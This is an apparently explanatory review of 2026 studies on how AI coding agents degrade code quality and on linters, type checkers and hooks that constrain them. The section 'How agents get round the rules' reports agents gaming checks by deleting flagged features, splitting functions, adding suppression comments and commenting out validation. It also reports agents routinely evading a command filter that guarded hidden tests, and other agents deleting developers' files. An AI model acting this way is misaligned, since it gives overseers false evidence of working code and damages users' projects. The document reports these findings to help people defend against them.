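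But GPT-5.5 also solved fewer checkpoints, 18 (9.2%) instead of 29 (14.8%). Each row comes from a single run, and one early error can make an agent fail several checkpoints, so some of this drop may be due to chance. GPT-5.3 Codex solved the same number with the anti-slop prompt as without it. Still, neither prompt raised the share of checkpoints with all tests passed for any model, and the anti-slop prompt lowered the core score for all three. One possible reason is that agents told to avoid extra checks also left out necessary ones. Separate results for the error-handling tests, with and without the prompt, would show whether this happened.

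The prompts made the initial code better, but it then deteriorated at about the same rate as without them. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that was better at the end than at the beginning.

The study doesn't establish why the decline continued, but the way the agents work suggests an explanation. Even a good first version suits only the first set of requirements, so someone has to reorganise the code when new ones arrive. Adding a branch is an easier and safer way for an agent to get all the tests to pass. The agents received the quality instructions again at every checkpoint, but "no god functions" doesn't specify which function has become too large. If a function gains three branches per checkpoint, an agent that focuses only on the latest addition may never notice that it has become a god function.

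The wording of the anti-slop prompt may have made this worse. From the second checkpoint onwards, it also included an instruction to focus only on the new features, which discourages the agent from reorganising old code. This can't be the whole explanation, because the plan-first prompt lacked that instruction and included one to reorganise code, yet it didn't stop the decline either.

### Naming the functions that are too complex

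If agents fail to reorganise because general advice doesn't point to a particular function, more specific feedback should help. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested this on 35 of the benchmark's problems. Whenever an agent changed code, the harness measured the complexity of the changed functions and sent the agent a list of those above 6, with a request to bring them under the limit.

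For comparison, a second group of agents received reminders at the same points in their work, with the same general advice, such as simplifying nested code and moving separate jobs into their own functions, but no measurements. A third group received no messages.

| Model | Effect of the reminder on erosion | Erosion with the reminder | Further effect of the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.202 | 0.430 | −0.428 |
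| GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.180 | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.383 | 0.046 | −0.045 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.133 | 0.696 | −0.692 |

When agents were given the measurements, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for all four models. So the decline that the prompts failed to stop can be prevented, at least as measured by this score. These agents brought 94% to 97% of the functions named in the messages under the limit, while agents given only the reminder did so for 4% to 18% of the functions over the limit. For Haiku 5.5, unlike the other models, the reminder accounted for almost all of the improvement.

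However, the agents had in effect been told how to get a good score, and they could get one just by splitting functions. To find out how much of the improvement came from splitting, Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion, counting every function called from only one place as part of its caller. For DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained.

The rest of the improvement still had some value. The total number of decision points in these three models' programs also fell, by 14% to 21%, which splitting alone can't achieve. The researchers read the 20 largest improvements in the DeepSeek and GLM runs and judged that 17 had divided the code into parts with a clear name and purpose. The recalculation undoes these sensible divisions as well as the arbitrary ones, so it probably understates the real gain.

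The measurements of complexity had no detectable effect on how many hidden tests the programs passed. When the researchers combined them with reports of lines that the agent's own tests didn't run, one of their analyses suggested a small loss of correctness. Orlanski and colleagues' data gives little evidence that less eroded code makes later work easier, since erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint.

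### An abandoned codebase at HumanLayer

The benchmark's programs go through at most eight rounds of changes. Dex Horthy, head of the developer-tools company HumanLayer, described a much longer experiment in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink* (September 2026). For three or four months, HumanLayer let agents develop software with little supervision and left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover from it.

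HumanLayer's code grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines. It included what Horthy calls an "insanely complicated state machine" (a part that tracks which stage a program is in and what may happen next), with four processes that exchanged messages in several ways. HumanLayer eventually archived the entire codebase.

This is one company's account, and no second team built the same software under closer supervision for comparison. HumanLayer also sells a tool that helps programmers stay in control of coding agents, so Horthy has a commercial reason to tell the story. But abandoning months of work is expensive, and the account describes the same kind of failure as the benchmark, in a program many times larger.

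Horthy also ran newer models on part of SlopCodeBench, six problems with 30 checkpoints in total. A Claude Fable model and a GPT Sol model each passed all the tests at 10 checkpoints, and two runs of Kimi K3 did so at eight and seven. Defects accumulated in every run. Ten out of 30 is about twice the best rate on the leaderboard, but Horthy acknowledges that six problems are too few for a reliable comparison.

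Horthy attributes the deterioration to agents imitating the code they find in a repository, so that each bad pattern makes the next one more likely. The copied option blocks in `forge` fit this description. But if imitation were the main cause, code that started out cleaner should have deteriorated more slowly. Code written with the anti-slop and plan-first prompts started out cleaner, and it mostly did not deteriorate more slowly.

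## Breaking an existing project's design, and the tools that prevent it

Most coding agents work on projects that already have a design, much of it unwritten. One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, a framework for building websites, where some database searches returned duplicates. A developer once tried to fix this by adding `distinct()`, which removes duplicates, and the change passed all the tests. Django's developers later withdrew it because it didn't work correctly with PostgreSQL, a common database. The problem stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose `Exists()`. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, gave the same problem to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro. It added `distinct()` and passed the benchmark's tests.

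### Design rules that the tests don't check

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, SWE-Shield, from discussions in which reviewers settle such questions. A language model reads the comments on past pull requests, six at a time, and extracts the reviewers' suggestions about design. It checks whether the code changed to match, and combines related suggestions into a design constraint. Each constraint describes a problem, the accepted ways of solving it and when each applies. For example, a constraint might require a function to pass errors to its caller instead of handling them itself. After two people checked which constraints were relevant to which tasks, 495 tasks from six projects and 1,787 constraints remained.

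Three language models vote on whether a solution satisfies a constraint, violates it, or makes a change the constraint doesn't apply to. Their verdicts matched those of human experts on 80.8% of a sample. The table shows six of the seven agents tested. Tasks from SWE-bench Pro need much larger changes than those from SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent and model | Tasks | Passed the tests | Kept every constraint that applied | Broke at least one | No constraint applied |
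|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 77.0% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 21.0% |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 73.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% |
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | Verified | 70.3% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 24.0% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pro | 42.7% | 50.2% | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | Pro | 18.2% | 40.7% | 43.1% | 16.2% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pro | 13.4% | 41.5% | 39.9% | 18.6% |

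Depending on the agent, between 43% and 57% of the solutions to which at least one constraint applied broke one or more. Solutions that passed the tests were about as likely to break a constraint as those that failed. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept every applicable constraint in 53% of the solutions that passed and 48% of those that failed, and the link between passing the tests and keeping the constraints was not statistically significant for any of the seven agents.

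These figures don't show that agents are worse than people. Yu and colleagues give no rate for the human solutions, though they found that some of those also broke constraints. Some constraints also come from the review of the pull request that solved the task, so an agent with only the earlier code would have had to guess what the reviewers would want.

One of the broken constraints concerns error handling. Django has a function that locks a file so that other programs can't use it at the same time. If another program already holds the lock, Python raises `BlockingIOError`, and the constraint requires the function to catch only that exception. The agent caught `OSError`, a much broader class that also covers faults such as a failing disk. A failing disk would then look like a file in use. `refunds_owed` had a similar problem, where a misspelt table name looked like a seller without refunds.

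The study tested whether agents break constraints because they don't know them. Each agent received the constraints for its task and was asked to revise its solution. The share of solutions that broke a constraint fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So not knowing the constraints explains only part of the problem, although some of the remaining violations may be mistakes by the judges. Fewer solutions passed the tests after the revision, except with GPT-5.

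### Rewriting what the project already has

In one of these revisions, the agent noticed that the project already had functions for finding a minimum and a maximum, but it still wrote its own version for some cases. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes a similar failure in pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint had to start storing its data in the standard folder, which differs between operating systems. The human fix called, in one line, a utility that returns the right folder on each system, while the model wrote specific folder paths into the code.

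In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often agents write a function that the project already has. A text search can't find a function that does the same job with different code, so they used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers representing what it does. The more alike two functions are, the closer their similarity score is to 1. A pull request's redundancy score is the highest similarity between any function it adds and any function already in the project. They excluded functions that the pull request only moved or renamed.

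In 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python framework for building agents, coding agents scored 0.287 on average and people scored 0.153. Ordinary measures hardly differed between the two groups. Across a larger set of Python projects, only five of the agents' file changes and six of people's had a complexity of 10 or more.

The result suggests that agents reuse less code, but it is weaker than it looks. A pull request that adds more functions is more likely to have a high maximum similarity, and Huang and colleagues don't report how many functions each group added. The gap was largest at similarities between 0.3 and 0.8, where two functions may only follow a common pattern. The result also comes from a single project, crewAI.

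*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found the opposite for duplicated text. In human-written files, 27.6% of lines were duplicates, substantially more than in AI-written files, mainly because people's code repeated lines from other files. The two findings are compatible if people copy and paste while agents write the same thing again in different words, as Huang and colleagues expected. A rewritten copy is arguably worse, because a programmer who fixes a bug in the original may not find the copy by searching for the same text.

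Huang and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on review comments from 3,858 pull requests and found less anger and disgust in comments on agents' work than on people's. They conclude that plausible-looking code lowers reviewers' guard. But the tone of a comment is poor evidence of whether the reviewer noticed duplicated code, and reviewers may see no point in getting angry with a machine.

### Too little structure, or too much

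Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, studied harm that developers had reported. They collected 16,586 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 AI coding tools and models, used language models to narrow these to 789, and confirmed 547 real incidents by hand. They classified 25 of these incidents as architectural degradation, which they divide into structural design flaws (necessary code with a badly wrong structure) and unwarranted abstractions (design machinery for a task that doesn't need any).

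In the marketplace, it would be a structural design flaw if the code for the seller's web page queried the database for refunds and worked out the payment itself, since the payment code already does this. An unwarranted abstraction might look like this:

```python
class TaxStrategy(ABC):
    @abstractmethod
    def apply(self, price): ...

class StandardTax(TaxStrategy):
    def apply(self, price):
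        return price + price * 20 // 100

class TaxStrategyFactory:
    def create(self, kind="standard"):
        return {"standard": StandardTax}[kind]()
```

The three classes allow for any number of tax rules, but the marketplace has only one, and a single line of code could apply it. Fixing the tax code means removing boundaries, whereas the web page needs a new one between it and the payment code. General advice to "improve the architecture" could therefore make either fault worse.

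The published example from the 25 incidents is an unwarranted abstraction. An agent had to update a deployment script, and it wrote wrappers to preserve the old way of calling a function instead of changing the function itself. Al Hasan and Biswas don't report separate counts for the two kinds, so we can't tell from their study which is more common.

The figure of 25 out of 547 (4.6%) also doesn't estimate how often agents damage a design. Developers are more likely to report an agent that deletes their files, as happened in many of the 134 incidents of destructive operations, than one that writes a clumsy class. Design damage may also take months to notice.

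The developer who reported the wrappers complained more generally that Claude Code often broke the rules in the project's CLAUDE.md file. A program can check a written rule after every change, even when the agent overlooks it.

### One check at the boundary and none inside

The best place to start is with a type that can't hold a bad value, like King's non-empty list. Suppose that agents have added three functions to the marketplace, each with its own guard:

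```python
def price_with_tax(price):
    if price is None or price <= 0:
        return 0
    return price + price * 20 // 100

def seller_fee(price):
    if not isinstance(price, int) or price <= 0:
        return 0
    return price * 5 // 100

def price_label(price):
    if not price:
        return "£0.00"
    return f"£{price // 100}.{price % 100:02d}"
```

The guards don't even agree. If the price is −500, the first two functions return 0, while the third produces a label with a negative amount. The alternative is to give prices their own type:

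```python
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Price:
    pence: int

    def __post_init__(self):
        if self.pence <= 0:
            raise ValueError("The price must be above zero.")

def parse_price(text: str) -> Price:
    return Price(int(text))

def price_with_tax(price: Price) -> int:
    return price.pence + price.pence * 20 // 100

def seller_fee(price: Price) -> int:
    return price.pence * 5 // 100

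def price_label(price: Price) -> str:
    return f"£{price.pence // 100}.{price.pence % 100:02d}"
```

One check now replaces the three guards. Python runs `__post_init__` whenever the program creates a `Price`, so no `Price` of zero or less can exist. `frozen=True` prevents later code from changing the amount. The function that reads the seller's form calls `parse_price` once and turns any `ValueError` into a message for the seller.

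Python ignores annotations such as `price: Price` when it runs the program. A separate program, the type checker, reads them and reports every call that passes the wrong type. If a new import passes the text "1999" to `seller_fee`, the type checker reports it before anyone runs the import.

BorisTheBrave counters agents' defensive code with more and more of this strict typing, because readers can then be sure that a value is already in a given state. Ronacher found that models may still write needless defensive code, but some type checkers can detect part of it. Pyright, a type checker for Python, has an optional rule, `reportUnnecessaryIsInstance`, that flags type tests whose results the annotations already determine. With the rule on, an agent that adds `isinstance(price, Price)` to `seller_fee` gets an error message.

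### Rules against silent handlers and oversized functions

Types don't stop an agent from swallowing an exception. For that a project can use a linter, a program that searches code for known bad patterns without running it. Ruff, a linter for Python, has several suitable rules, which a project has to switch on if they aren't among the defaults:

| Ruff rule | What it flags |
|---|---|
| `E722` | `except:` with no exception type |
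| `BLE001` | `except Exception:`, unless the block raises the exception again or logs it in full |
| `S110` | an `except` block that contains only `pass` |
| `C901` | a function whose cyclomatic complexity exceeds a chosen limit |

`BLE001` flags the faulty version of `refunds_owed` but accepts the loop that catches only `DatabaseUnavailable`.

The complexity messages that almost eliminated structural erosion in SlopCodeBench did much less for existing projects. Chapados and colleagues tested them on SWE-EVO, a benchmark in which agents update published software to its next release. The messages lowered erosion by only 0.003 to 0.011, from an average of 0.33, and the effect was statistically clear for two of the four models. Most of the code in such a project is older than the agent's change, so the agent could hardly change the score. A limit on changed functions can stop an old project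 from getting worse, but it won't repair code that nobody changes.

Linter messages can also lead agents to break working code. In *LintEval* (2026), three models cleaned up files over three rounds of linter feedback. They removed more of the flagged problems than after a single round, but slightly fewer of their revisions passed the tests.

### Which module may import which

A linter mostly examines one file at a time, while the wrong-layer fault involves two. Many projects divide their code into layers and allow each layer to use only those below it. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that projects often define such rules but rarely test them. A test needs only a few lines. This one uses Import Linter, a tool for Python projects:

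```ini
[importlinter]
root_package = marketplace

[importlinter:contract:layers]
name = Marketplace layers
type = layers
layers =
    marketplace.web
    marketplace.payments
    marketplace.storage
```

The tool reads every `import` statement, builds a graph of which module depends on which, and looks for a chain of imports from a lower layer to a higher one. If an agent writes an amount-formatting function in `web` and then imports it into `payments`, the test fails and names both modules. The function belongs in a lower layer, where both can use it. ArchUnit does the same for Java.

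*ContextCov* (2026) applies this idea by turning rules that a project has already written for its agents into checks. Its example is VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, where a function for tidying file paths belongs in the bottom layer, `base`. An agent working on the editor's interface may put it in `workbench` instead, and the check reports the misplaced file. Rules about what a piece of code is responsible for are harder to check because file paths and imports don't reveal its purpose, so *ContextCov* leaves these rules to a language model.

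An import test also misses design violations that add no import. If an agent copies the 20% tax formula into a web page, the page imports nothing new and the test passes.

### Rejecting the commit

These checks are of little use if the agent doesn't run them. Git, the program that records a project's history, can run a script called a pre-commit hook before it saves a change:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
ruff check . && pyright && lint-imports && pytest
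```

The four commands run the linter, the type checker, the import test and the ordinary tests. If one fails, the script stops and Git blocks the commit. The agent sees the error message and can fix the code and try again.

Anyone can skip the hook with `git commit --no-verify`, so the same commands should also run in continuous integration, on a server that the agent doesn't control. *GenAI-based development platform* (2026) recommends both hooks and continuous integration, along with automated reviews and a checklist for the agent, because agents don't follow instructions consistently. Of these four, only the checklist relies on the agent following instructions.

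The wording of an error message matters because it becomes part of the agent's prompt. "Layer violation" only identifies the problem, while "move this function to `marketplace.payments`" also gives the fix. A team at OpenAI included the fix in its messages. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team spent five months building a product in which Codex wrote every line. According to *Harness Engineering*, a summary of that account, the code had six layers in a fixed order, and tests blocked any change that broke the order. The product has daily users inside the company, and Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the usual time. But OpenAI sells Codex, so it has an interest in reporting good results. No second team built the product without the tests, so the account shows that the method is workable but not how much the tests contributed.

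### A controlled test of rule checking

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Most of them broke a rule of the project, for example by having a module in the data layer import a web page. In some runs, Claude Code was told only to review the changes against the project's conventions and fix any problems. In others, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker, which gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair, but no solution.

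The checker also alerts the agent if it has removed a file that the pull request added. Wynter repeated the runs with this deletion check turned off. Each model had 125 runs in each condition. A run counts as repaired only if the code compiles and keeps its feature.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Feature removed, alone | Feature removed, with findings | Feature removed, with findings but no deletion check |
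|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 runs | 7 runs | 19 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 runs | 2 runs | 29 runs |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 runs | 0 runs | 17 runs |

The agents could make most of the repairs but often didn't know the rule. When the defect was visible in the code, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name, they repaired it in 14 or 15 of 15 runs without the findings. When the defect broke an architectural rule, they repaired it in 5 to 19 of 45 runs without the findings and in 35 to 45 with them. Sonnet 5.5 with the findings succeeded in twice as many runs as the larger Fable 5.1 without them, at about a fifth of the cost.

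The checker also reduced needless editing. Wynter included five pull requests without defects. Agents working alone usually changed their code anyway, while agents whose checker reported nothing left it unchanged.

Wynter's company sells CodeAssure, and the comparison favours it. The checker found all 31 defects, and its agents knew exactly where to look. An agent given the same rules as plain text might have done nearly as well, but the study didn't test this. In a real project, many violations concern rules that nobody has put into a checker. Nine free tools with their standard settings found only 8 of the 31 defects, since a general-purpose linter contains no rules about a particular project's layers. Someone has to write those rules, although an agent can help. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* recommends adding a check whenever a mistake keeps happening.

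### How agents get round the rules

The removed features are the clearest example of an agent satisfying a rule without serving its purpose. If an agent deletes the file that contains a violation, the checker counts this as a success unless someone has anticipated the shortcut, as Wynter did.

Complexity limits have a similar weakness. When Chapados and colleagues had agents rebuild Python libraries from their specifications, messages about complexity lowered the erosion scores of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. But the total number of branches in their code changed by less than 4%, so the agents had mostly moved branches into other functions.

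The rule against broad exception handlers is just as easy to satisfy. Since `BLE001` accepts a handler that logs the whole error, an agent can get `refunds_owed` past it by changing one line:

```python
    except Exception:
        log.exception("Could not read refunds, using 0")
        return 0
```

The log entry is more detailed, but the marketplace still overpays the seller. Types have the same limitation, because they can exclude impossible values but not possible values that are wrong. If `parse_price` catches the `ValueError` and returns `Price(1)`, every later function receives a valid price that nobody entered.

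An agent can also switch a rule off. Adding the comment `# noqa: BLE001` to the end of a line makes Ruff ignore rule BLE001 on that line, and an agent that can edit the configuration can raise the complexity limit from 10 to 100. Al Hasan and Biswas found 13 incidents of what they call evasive repair, in which an agent hid a failure instead of fixing it. In one, the agent responded to a type error by commenting out the validation code that caused it.

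Such evasion is easier to prevent if the restriction is outside the agent's control. In one experiment by Chapados and colleagues, a filter blocked commands containing certain words to keep agents away from hidden tests and finished code, but the agents routinely got around it. In two others, the operating system denied access, and every attempt failed. Wynter made the rule files read-only. A project can do the same with its linter configuration, and have continuous integration reject any new `# noqa` comment that a person hasn't approved.

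Some faults aren't covered by any rule. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, looked for inconsistencies between the parts of a repository, such as its code, configuration and database structure. Type checkers, tests and security scanners missed the vast majority of the inconsistencies in code written by two leading models.

No rule in the hook above would flag `TaxStrategyFactory` either. Its functions are short, its complexity is minimal, its types are correct and it imports nothing from a higher layer. A strict complexity limit may even encourage such code, because splitting a function in two is one way to meet the limit. Whether the three classes are excessive depends on whether the marketplace will soon need a second tax rule, which a person has to judge. Whether `Price` is justified also depends on the program. It is worth having when dozens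 of functions handle prices, but it would be an unwarranted abstraction in a script that reads one price and prints one label.

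## Agents building on agent code: two studies that disagree

In SlopCodeBench, code quality declined as agents extended their own programs. But the benchmark has no human-written versions of those programs, so it can't show whether a person's code would have made the next change easier. A direct test must have an agent attempt the same task on two versions of the same project, one with an agent's work in it and one with a developer's.

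Two studies ran this test. In both, agents' success rate was about five percentage points lower when they built on agents' code instead of developers' code, but the studies disagree about the cause. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to code debt, meaning code that passes its tests but makes later changes harder. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to inherited test failures, meaning tests of earlier work that already fail when the next task begins. In the second study's data, agent code that passes all the earlier tests is as good a starting point as developers' code.

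Pan and colleagues' results imply that agents' code poses little risk to a project that keeps its tests passing, while Patel and colleagues' results imply that an agent's code can pass every test and still cause problems for the next agent that builds on it.

### The same functions, restored twice

Patel and colleagues' method, CodeThread, starts from tasks in four existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Each task has an issue (a report of a bug or missing feature), the project's code before anyone dealt with the issue, and hidden tests.

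The researchers delete the bodies of certain functions in that code and keep only their names and parameters. A language model then describes what each function has to do, including its edge cases and the exceptions it raises, and an agent rewrites the function bodies from these descriptions. This produces the agent version of the project, and the untouched code is the human version. Finally, an agent tries to solve the original issue, now called the follow-on issue, once on each version. The researchers use the same model and the same tests for both attempts.

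An agent version qualifies only if it passes every test that the human version passes and still fails the tests for the follow-on issue. The second condition removes versions in which the agent had already solved that issue. On SWE-bench Verified, between 186 and 233 of the 441 tasks qualified, depending on the model.

The table shows how many percentage points the resolve rate rose or fell when agents worked on the agent version instead of the human one. It covers the 406 tasks that qualified for all four models.

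| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

In 12 of the 16 combinations, agents did worse on the agent version. The largest drop, 13.1 points, was on SWE-bench Pro and is one of the more reliable figures, because that benchmark contributes 259 of the tasks. The exceptions are weak evidence that agent code can be better. Claude's 6.2-point gain on FeatBench amounts to one task out of 16, and GPT-5's 3.1-point gain on SWE-bench Multilingual amounts to one task out of 32. GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on FeatBench is also weak evidence, because it amounts to only two tasks.

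Patel and colleagues also give the counts for every task that qualified for a given model, about 2,560 pairs of runs. Added together, the counts show that agents solved 53% of the follow-on issues on the human versions and 48% on the agent versions. Overall, the success rate was about 1 percentage point lower on the agent versions for GPT-5 and about 9 points lower for GLM 4.7. Among the shared tasks, the average drop was 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does.

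### Changed behaviour predicted failure better than complexity

In 454 pairs of runs, the agent solved the follow-on issue on only one of the two versions, the human version in 292 pairs and the agent version in 162. Patel and colleagues used logistic regression to look for features of the code that predict which version the agent failed on. This statistical model estimates how each feature changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant.

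Four of the features compared the two versions' length and complexity, including cyclomatic complexity. None predicted the outcome, with odds ratios between 0.92 and 1.03 (1 means no effect). But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for cyclomatic complexity runs from 0.53 to 1.61, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

The clearest predictor in the restored code was a change in how it validates input or handles errors. Among pairs where the agent failed on only one version, such a change multiplied the odds that the failure was on the agent version by 1.83 (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). For example, if 60 of every 100 such failures were on the agent version without the change (odds of 1.5), about 73 would be with it (odds of about 2.75). This doesn't mean that changed error handling makes failure 1.83 times as likely in general.

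A language model labeled which agent versions had changed in this way. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 48 on the relevant point. Labels from a second model gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70.

One of the published examples comes from Redis, a database that can spread its data over several servers. The C function `clusterManagerMoveSlot` moves a portion of the data, called a slot, from one server to another. The difference between the two versions looks roughly like this in Python, with invented names and an invented keyword:

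```python
# Human version
if not assigned:
    return False

# Agent version
if not assigned:
    if "unreachable" in error:
        print(error)
    else:
        return False
```

When a step fails, the human version stops and reports the failure to the code that called the function. The agent version searches the error message for certain words. If it finds one, it prints the message and continues as if the step had worked, so the calling code can't detect the failure. `refunds_owed` had the same fault. The earlier tests didn't detect the difference, so this version qualified. The agent didn't change this behaviour when it worked on the follow-on issue, so the new test failed.

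Other examples show that the category covers more than needless checks. In a Python project, the agent's version accepted a call with two lists that the human version rejected. In a web interface, the agent gave a menu option a "disabled" property, so clicking the option no longer opened a dialog, and all nine follow-on tests failed. The odds ratio therefore supports a warning about changed checks in general, whether the agent added, removed or altered them. Possible reasons why models add validation, such as training rewards, would explain only some of these cases.

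### How much the changed behaviour explains

The regression explains little of the variation. Its McFadden R² was 0.069, where 0 means the features fit the data no better than a model without them. Two other features predicted failure on the agent version: a second patch longer than the one written on the human version, and an easier task. Neither shows a programmer what to fix in the restored code.

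Patel and colleagues then used a language model to trace 262 individual failures. In each case, the agent had failed only on the agent version, and the restored code differed from the original in more than style. The difference survived the second change unaltered in 85.9% of these cases, but the model linked it to the failing test in only 54 (20.6%). It classified 74.4% of the failures as unrelated to the difference.

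Chance probably accounts for many of the unrelated failures. Each agent attempted each version only once, and a second attempt can turn out differently even if the code is identical. If the 162 results that favoured the agent version were all luck, luck should also account for about 162 of the 292 failures. That would leave about 130 that the agents' code could have caused, and 54 is a sizeable part of 130. This estimate is rough because the code may also have caused some of the 162 successes. A stronger test would restore the human behaviour in the few lines that differ and run the failing test again.

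### SWE-Maintain: three tasks in a row

Pan and colleagues built SWE-Maintain, published in October 2026, from the histories of 50 Python projects. It has 100 episodes, each with three real changes in their original order, such as a bug fix followed by two new features. The researchers replayed the developers' changes and confirmed that the tests of earlier steps still passed, except where a developer had deliberately changed the behaviour. So if an earlier test fails during an agent's run, the cause is something the agent did or failed to do.

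An agent attempts the second and third tasks from two starting points. One contains the developers' solutions to the earlier tasks, as in an ordinary benchmark, and the other contains the agent's own. The agent starts a new session each time and never sees the tests. Pan and colleagues ran five systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which produced 1,996 pairs of runs on the later tasks.

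All ten combinations of system and model solved fewer new tasks when they started from their own code, by 5.6 points on average (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). The gap was 4.0 points at the second task and 7.2 at the third. At the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction. That shows roughly how much results vary by chance, and the later gaps are much larger.

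The drop grows to 14.0 points if a solution must also pass the tests of all earlier tasks. In 68% of the later runs that started from agents' own code, some of those tests were already failing before the agent began. The table separates these runs from the rest. The last row leaves out ten tasks that the agent's earlier work had already solved and 18 for which the researchers couldn't check whether it had.

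| State of the agent's code at the start | Pairs | All tests passed, from developers' code | All tests passed, from agent's code | Difference, all tests | Difference, new task's tests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Some earlier tests fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| All earlier tests pass | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| All pass, new task not yet solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

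Part of the 21.9-point gap comes from the scoring, because an agent that starts with a broken test has to repair it without being asked. This doesn't affect the 7.6-point gap, which covers only the new task. Where all earlier tests passed, the disadvantage disappeared. The difference there was +2.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +6.1, which is compatible with no effect.

One pair of tasks shows how a failure spreads. In `unidiff`, a library that reads lists of code changes, Claude Code had to add a function that accepts such a list as text. The developer's solution wrapped the text so that the library could read it like a file. The agent split the text into lines, which removed the line endings that the rest of the library needed, so the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the library accept text. The agent read its earlier solution, copied the mistake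 and failed again. When it started from the developer's code instead, it copied the correct method and passed.

Some inherited failures don't involve a mistake like this one. In 28% of the cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. In another 26%, the failing tests involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, and an agent can fail such a test by choosing a different name from the developer's. But even where the inherited code ran and gave wrong results, the agents' success rate on new tasks was 4.4 points lower.

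### A third comparison, with a larger drop

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, ran a similar comparison on 100 chains of related bugs, most of them three bugs long. Their seven models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On average, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the code contained the developers' earlier fixes, but only 36.5% when it contained their own. Pan and colleagues say that ChainSWE can't separate the difficulty of a later task from the effect of the inherited code. The runs that started from the developers' fixes do separate the two, although Jin and colleagues didn't divide their results by whether the earlier tests passed.

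The drop is probably larger than in SWE-Maintain partly because of how the researchers chose the bugs. The bugs in a chain affect overlapping code, and the researchers included a chain only if another model could fix more than half of its bugs when starting from the developers' code. This selection favours tasks that models do well on from that starting point.

In the standard setup, 48% of the failures on second and third bugs were on bugs that the same agent had fixed when it started from the developers' code. Over-editing makes a change harder to review, but incomplete earlier fixes caused about nine times as many of these failures, among those that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single file. In one chain, the developers' fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two that the issue mentioned, and a later test failed because the other changes were missing.

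### Why the cost vanished in one study and not the other

The agent versions in CodeThread also passed their earlier tests. Pan and colleagues' reasoning implies that these versions should have been as good as the human ones, but there was a gap of about five points.

The studies most likely disagree because their tests covered different things. In SWE-Maintain, each earlier task has tests that fail before the developers' change and pass after it, and reviewers matched each test to a requirement in the instruction. An agent that passes them has probably done the earlier task properly. CodeThread relies on whatever tests the project already had for the deleted functions. Projects often leave error handling untested, and the agent versions in the examples differ from the originals in this kind of untested behaviour.

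The tasks differ too. CodeThread's follow-on issues build on the functions the agent has just restored. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks are independent of the earlier ones, and the typical task changes 17 lines in one file. If an agent hardly touches its earlier code, any debt in that code is unlikely to cause problems. But Pan and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. When an agent's earlier change had reached functions that the next task needed, the agent was more likely to succeed at a task it had failed when starting from the developers' code. They call this analysis exploratory, and it is based on 53 such successes.

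The disadvantage of building on agent code seems to grow with the size of the change. Adding up CodeThread's counts by benchmark gives a gap of about 3 points on SWE-bench Verified, where the fixes are small and all in Python. The gap is about 6 points on SWE-bench Pro, where the average solution changes five files. The tasks in SWE-Maintain are closer to those in SWE-bench Verified.

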